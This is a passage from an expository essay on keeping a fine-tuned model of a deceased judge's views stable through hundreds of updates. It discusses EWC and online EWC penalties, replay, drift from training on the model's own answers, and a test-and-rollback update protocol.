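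The personalised version won't escape the objection if it falls back towards generic answers, as Peng and colleagues' digital twins did. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects these predictors in its title. The judge's family would face a similar dilemma. If the judge's letters settle whether to continue treatment, the family can read them. If they don't, the model may be guessing, though it might instead find a pattern across thousands of pages that no relative has time to read. Researchers could test this by asking paired medical questions of people who can still answer them and checking whether the model predicts both answers.

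A patient with dementia may also say things that contradict their earlier values. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that wishes formed while competent should prevail, and Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient's present interests count too. A model trained on the patient's earlier writings can help identify only the earlier wishes, so doctors still have to observe the patient to judge their present interests.

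Advance directives could reduce the guesswork, but most people don't write one, and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* The judge could leave similar instructions for the model that list the subjects on which it may extrapolate and name the person who may correct it.

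After the judge's death, nobody can confirm the model's extrapolations, but the school can test how well it extrapolates. It could train a copy on everything up to the judge's last five years, teach it the facts that emerged in those years, and compare its answers with what the judge wrote during them. If the copy fails to predict the judge's actual changes of mind, the school has little reason to trust the model about later ones.

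Until the model passes testing, it should not give a verdict on the plant. It can report that the judge supported the plant as the cheapest low-carbon option and that the plant is now the most expensive. The judge's executor could restrict the model or shut it down, but the executor's approval wouldn't make the model's guess the judge's opinion.

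## Do the protections last through hundreds of updates?

A protection that works for one update can fail over hundreds, because small shifts can add up and a penalty can fade or become so strong that the model stops learning. The longest experiment below covers only 50 tasks, and the one on people's own writing averages 9 to 14 updates per person, so we can only infer what would happen to the judge's model after 200 lessons.

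### A reference that moves

Every anchor holds the updated model close to some earlier version, and the school has to decide which one. Last month's version is convenient because it already contains last month's facts. But anchoring to it limits only how far the model moves in each update, so the total change can keep growing as updates accumulate.

Suppose that 200 updates each move the weights equally far. If their directions are unrelated, the model ends up about √200, or 14, steps from the original. If the directions all agree, it ends up 200 steps away. In general, the distance after *n* updates is

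$$\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,c} \;\text{ steps}$$

where *c* is the average cosine between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Even a *c* of 0.05 gives 47 steps. Lessons could easily agree this much if they all come from one slanted publisher, or if training keeps pulling the model towards the base model's usual opinions.

Suppose the model has a 99% probability of answering "never" to a question about executions, and each lesson lowers the log-odds of that answer by 0.03. No single lesson changes the probability by more than 0.75 percentage points, far too little for the school's tests to detect, so each version passes a comparison with the one before. But after 200 lessons the probability is about 20%. Comparing each version with the original would probably reveal the loss by lesson 100, when the probability is 83%. If the changes were the same size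 but random in sign, the probability would typically stay between 98% and 99%.

A penalty can fail in the same way. In the one-weight example with λ = 10 and *F* = 1, a lesson moved the weight 9% of the way to its target. If the school re-centres the penalty on the weight's new value after each lesson, every further lesson with the same target moves the weight 9% of the remaining distance. The weight has gone 61% of the way after 10 lessons and 99% after 50. A penalty centred on the original weight would hold it at 9% however many lessons followed. But that penalty also pulls the model away from facts it has learned since, so the school has to keep replaying those facts.

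Replay also has a moving reference if last month's model writes this month's replayed answers. Marek and colleagues did this with their four arithmetic tasks and found no measurable forgetting. However, those tasks have exact answers, and the model regenerated the replayed answers only three times.

### Penalties that pile up

In the original form of EWC, every lesson adds its own penalty. Suppose each penalty on a weight has λ*F* = 1 and the new lesson pulls equally hard. With *n* penalties in place, the weight moves

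$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

of the way to its new target. That is 50% with one penalty, 10% with nine and 1% with 99, which a school that teaches monthly would reach in about eight years.

If each penalty counts its lesson once, the weight in this example always equals the average of all the targets so far. This is correct if every lesson is still true. But new tax rates replace old ones, so a model that averages them will be wrong almost every year.

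Real lessons use partly different weights, which should slow the build-up. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) trained networks on a sequence of Atari games and measured how well each network learned a new game. Networks with EWC scored 50% to 55% of what a network trained only on the new game did, while networks with no protection scored 98% to 125%. Schwarz and colleagues attribute the low EWC scores to accumulated penalties, but the score was 55% after one earlier game and 54% after five. Nearly all the loss came from the first penalty, so the results don't show the steady decline in the formula.

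Their alternative, online EWC, keeps one running total of importance and multiplies it by a number γ below 1 at each update:

$$F^{\text{total}}_{\text{new}} = \gamma F^{\text{total}}_{\text{old}} + F_{\text{lesson}}$$

Old penalties then fade, and the network keeps some ability to learn. In the one-weight example, the choice of γ has these effects:

| γ | Original penalty left after 50 updates | Left after 200 updates | How far a weight moves towards a new target in the long run |
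|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | 100% | 100% | Less with every update |
| 0.99 | 61% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 0.004% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | Practically nothing | 10% |

Any fade fast enough to let the model learn a lot also removes most of the judge's protection within a few years. Schwarz and colleagues used a fade factor of 0.95 for online EWC alone and 0.99 in a larger system that first learns each task in a separate network.

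The table overstates the remaining protection, because online EWC centres the whole penalty on the latest weights. The remaining part of the judge's penalty therefore resists further movement but doesn't pull the model back towards its earlier weights. Online EWC also rescales *F* so that every task counts equally, which would make one page of tax rules count as much as forty years of letters.

These weaknesses hardly showed when 50 handwritten alphabets were learned in sequence. Online EWC kept the first alphabet about as well as ordinary EWC. After a single pass, average accuracy over all 50 was 70.0% with online EWC, 67.3% with ordinary EWC and 26.2% with no protection, while separate networks for each alphabet reached 88.3%. But in a test meant to imitate hard problems, with a very small network and no tuning, ordinary EWC preserved accuracy on the first of five tasks better than online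 EWC. That result matters more to the school than the average because the judge's corpus would be the first task.

### Does EWC count the corpus twice?

Online EWC builds on an objection in Huszár's *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017). Kirkpatrick and colleagues had derived their penalty for two tasks, then added another penalty for each further task. Huszár argued that this counts the early data more than once. The weights after the second task already reflect the first task's penalty, so a penalty centred on them includes the first task's influence, and adding the old penalty counts it again.

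In the one-weight example, the corpus pulls the weight towards 0 and the first lesson pulls it towards 1 with equal strength, so it settles at 0.5. For the next lesson, EWC keeps the penalty centred on 0 and adds another centred on 0.5. Together they pull the weight towards 0.25, as if the corpus counted three times as much as the first lesson. Huszár's derivation instead gives a single penalty centred on 0.5.

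He repeated the criticism in a journal letter, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018), where he also called EWC "remarkably effective". In *Reply to Huszár* (2018), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues defended the penalty as empirically valid. They accepted his assumptions for simple linear regression but not for their more complex tasks, and wanted experiments to settle the matter. The results from Schwarz and colleagues don't clearly favour either side.

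Huszár is right about the mathematics, but his conclusion assumes that all tasks deserve equal weight. The school wants the judge's commitments to count for more than the tax rules, so a bias towards the earliest material may suit it. Huszár also describes a version with separate, corrected penalties that lets the trainer drop one dataset's penalty and relearn that dataset. The school could therefore keep a permanent penalty for the corpus, centred on the original weights, and drop the penalty for last year's tax rules when new rules arrive. This combination is an inference from the derivations.

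### Following people through a stream of their own writing

*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated updates on real people's writing. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. The hypernetwork keeps a state for each user, revises it with each new batch of the user's writing, and produces a new adapter from it. The state takes up 8.7 megabytes however long the user's history grows, and updating it requires no further training.

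Before it reads a new batch, WASP mixes the user's previous state with a starting state:

$$Z_{\text{start}} = (1-\Lambda)\,Z_{\text{common}} + \Lambda\,Z_{\text{previous}}$$

The gate Λ and *Z*_common are both learned in training, and *Z*_common is the same for every user. So the only fixed point in the system is something like the typical user, and nothing pulls the state back to the original person. If Λ were 0.9 and the new writing added nothing, 0.5% of the original state would remain after 50 updates, the same as with a penalty with a fade of 0.9.

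The researchers tested WASP on 200 Amazon reviewers and 200 scientists, each time asking for the person's next reviews or abstracts. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures shared words:

| Method | Reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the task but not on the person | 0.2789 | 0.3985 |
| The same model with the whole history in its prompt | 0.2866 | 0.4029 |
| A new adapter trained on the whole history at each update | 0.3263 | 0.3924 |
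| WASP after the first batch only | 0.3292 | 0.4013 |
| WASP with updates | 0.3357 | 0.4052 |

Updating improved scores by less than 0.01 on both tasks compared with reading only the first batch, and performance stayed stable as histories grew. On abstracts, putting the whole history in the prompt scored higher than updating on two other measures of overlap. The test data average about 9 updates per reviewer and 14 per scientist.

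A smaller test, closer to the judge's problem, used invented film fans who said whether they liked each of four genres, then reversed some preferences, confirmed others and left the rest unmentioned. After one update, WASP was right about every reversed preference and 99.7% of the unmentioned ones. That is the pattern the school wants. But the hypernetwork had trained on 96,000 similar episodes in which every reversal was genuine, so it might update on a careless remark as readily as on a real change of mind.

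Xie and colleagues also measured the similarity between different users' adapters in the version without updates. The average cosine similarity was 0.57, compared with 0.998 for a rival hypernetwork that gave everyone almost the same adapter. Repeating this measurement after every update would show whether the gate gradually makes users' adapters more alike.

### Learning from the model's own answers

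Conversations with the model are a current and plentiful source of training data. Lennybot's 100 conversations a day come to about 3,000 a month. But the model wrote half of each transcript. If the school trains on the model's answers as though they were the judge's, a mistake in one month becomes training data for the same mistake in the next. WASP and SPRInG avoid this problem by learning from what people wrote themselves.

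The loop's speed depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely words. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the judge opposed all searches without a warrant, but the model's answers allow them 60% of the time. If the model repeatedly answers at a temperature of 0.5 and learns to reproduce those answers exactly, the wrong answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two, 96% after three and 99.8% after four. Even if the judge's real answer made up 10% of each batch of training answers, the right answer would still fall from 40% to about 11%.

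At a temperature of 1 there is no such push, but chance has a similar effect in the long run. Suppose the model answers "never" to a question about executions 90% of the time, and each month it learns the exact proportions in a sample of 50 of its own answers. The share of "never" answers changes at random from month to month, and once it reaches 0% or 100% it stays there. After 200 months the model would almost certainly give only one answer, with about a 10% chance that it would not be "never".

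*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) provides indirect evidence on one round of this. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Training once on solutions sampled at a temperature of 1 barely changed the model's probabilities. Training on solutions sampled at 0.5 made it much more certain of its usual choices, though it still solved about as many problems. Sheikh kept only correct solutions, but the school has no answer key for the judge's opinions.

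The school can still use the conversations if it keeps only the visitors' questions. The judge could answer some of them, and the original model could answer the rest.

### Does drilling make an adapter fragile?

Monthly replay of a small corpus repeats the same passages many times, and Sheikh's main experiment tested what such repetition does when the model later learns something else. He trained one adapter on 579 solutions, each seen about eight times, and another on 4,480 solutions seen once. A third adapter used the 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution nearly every time. He then trained all three on unrelated material and measured how many mathematics problems they solved:

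| Training on solutions | Before later training | After one pass of ordinary instructions | After a short, harsh round of instructions | After a harsh round of bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same 579 problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The harsh rounds used three times the learning rate. New solutions to the same problems prevented the damage, so the cause was the repeated wording, not the small number of problems. The effect went in the same direction in further runs and on other models, but its size ranged from 13 to 61 points in the harsh round of instructions.

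The later training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. Five updates on a total of 160 reasoning examples restored nearly all of it. In a gentler round of training, the loss of skill almost disappeared when the original solutions made up 6.25% of each batch.

A drilled commitment could likewise pass every test on the day the school finishes a lesson and weaken during the next one. This is an inference, because solving equations differs from holding a view, and because Sheikh found a different pattern for a skill that was new to the base model, where the main harm from repetition was poorer learning. Both risks give the school further reason to vary the wording of the commitments it replays, and it should never teach a lesson without some replay.

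### What happens when the base model is replaced?

An adapter is made for one base model, and base models change often. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. A new base may have different layers and a different vocabulary, so the old adapter may not load. When the researchers updated a base model without changing its structure, the old adapter loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

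Heirloom uses the old personal model as a teacher. It asks that model questions from the user's history, saves the probability of each possible answer, and trains an adapter for the new base to match them. The main test had 19 people whose models predicted which of 15 tags they would give a film. Each cell shows the change in accuracy in points, then the share of previously right answers that became wrong:

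| On the new base | Qwen, about 2 billion weights | Qwen, 4 billion | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's standard adapter | −15.4, 47% | −12.1, 38% | −13.7, 38% |
| Heirloom, from the old model's answers | +1.9, 14% | +0.6, 15% | −0.3, 13% |
| Retraining on the person's own tags | +2.4, 21% | +2.3, 15% | +0.1, 17% |

Heirloom maintained average accuracy, but about one in seven right answers became wrong while other answers improved. If these losses were random, fewer than half of the originally right answers would stay right through five replacements in a row. Firmly held answers would probably be lost less often, but the school should test each commitment separately after a replacement.

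Copying the old model also copies its mistakes, while retraining on the person's own choices corrects more of them. On headline writing, the only free-text task, retraining scored clearly higher than Heirloom. A school that still has the corpus should therefore use the judge's own words as well as the old model's answers. The study covers only one replacement at a time, so it doesn't test how errors build up when each model is trained on the previous one's answers.

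### One update, from start to finish

Suppose the school has taught sixty monthly lessons and now has another set of tax rules to teach. The school keeps permanent copies of the finished model from before the first lesson, that model's answers to the reference set, and the importance estimates from the corpus. It also saves every accepted version. At 34 megabytes per adapter, 200 versions take up less than 7 gigabytes.

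The school trains a candidate, starting from the current version, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{original}})^2$$

The replayed material contains the judge's answers on the commitments, the original model's answers to general instructions, and every fact from earlier lessons that is still true. It leaves out outdated facts, such as last year's tax rules. λ₂ should be fairly small, since the weights have to move some distance from their original values to store sixty lessons' worth of facts.

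The candidate then answers some paired cases and questions about the new rules in unfamiliar wording, and it answers the question about each commitment 50 times. The school compares the answers about commitments with the original ones, and with the judge's own if the judge is alive. It should change a stored answer only when the judge has really revised the view. To check for fragility, the school can also train a throwaway copy on something unrelated, such as chess openings, and ask that copy about the commitments again.

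The school will test 20 commitments at each of 200 updates, for a total of 4,000 tests. A 5% threshold would produce about 200 false alarms, while a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would produce about four but miss more small shifts. Comparing every version with the original lets the school catch some of these shifts later, because a shift that continues will grow until it is large enough to detect.

If the candidate fails, the school keeps using the current version and tries again with more replay or a stronger penalty. It must not keep retraining until something passes, because if a test catches a certain amount of drift 80% of the time, at least one of three equally drifted candidates has a 49% chance of passing. The school should therefore also test any candidate trained after a failure on new questions.

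Once a year, the school discards the chain of updates and trains a new adapter on the corpus and all the facts that are still true. No version is then more than 12 updates from a fresh start. In the first example, that means 3.5 to 12 steps instead of 14 to 200. The new adapter has to pass the same tests because training is partly random. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same retraining for the same person, accuracy differed by 2 to 3 points on average between the two runs.

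Other researchers have tested most of these steps separately, though never on a person's commitments:

| Step | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the original model's answers | Shi and colleagues, one lesson | General decline fell from 28.1 to 2.4 points |
| Keep the penalties from early tasks | Schwarz and colleagues, 50 alphabets | 67% average accuracy, compared with 26% without protection |
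| Track distance from a fixed model | Paula and colleagues, three tasks | A warning sign, with no threshold for action |
| Add replay to protect a drilled skill | Sheikh, one later round | Extra loss fell from 13.1 to 1.1 points |
| Rebuild from the whole history | Xie and colleagues, about 9 to 14 updates | Better than no personal training on reviews, worse on abstracts |

Rolling back restores the old weights by definition, but none of these studies measured how well a school could use its tests to decide when to roll back, and none ran the whole cycle. The disappointing result for rebuilding on abstracts also suggests that each year's new adapter won't always be better than the one it replaces, so the school should keep whichever agrees more closely with the judge.

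A school that has deleted the judge's letters can't rebuild the model from them. It can still return to the saved original model and teach it all the current facts at once. This removes the accumulated drift but not the original model's mistakes about the judge.
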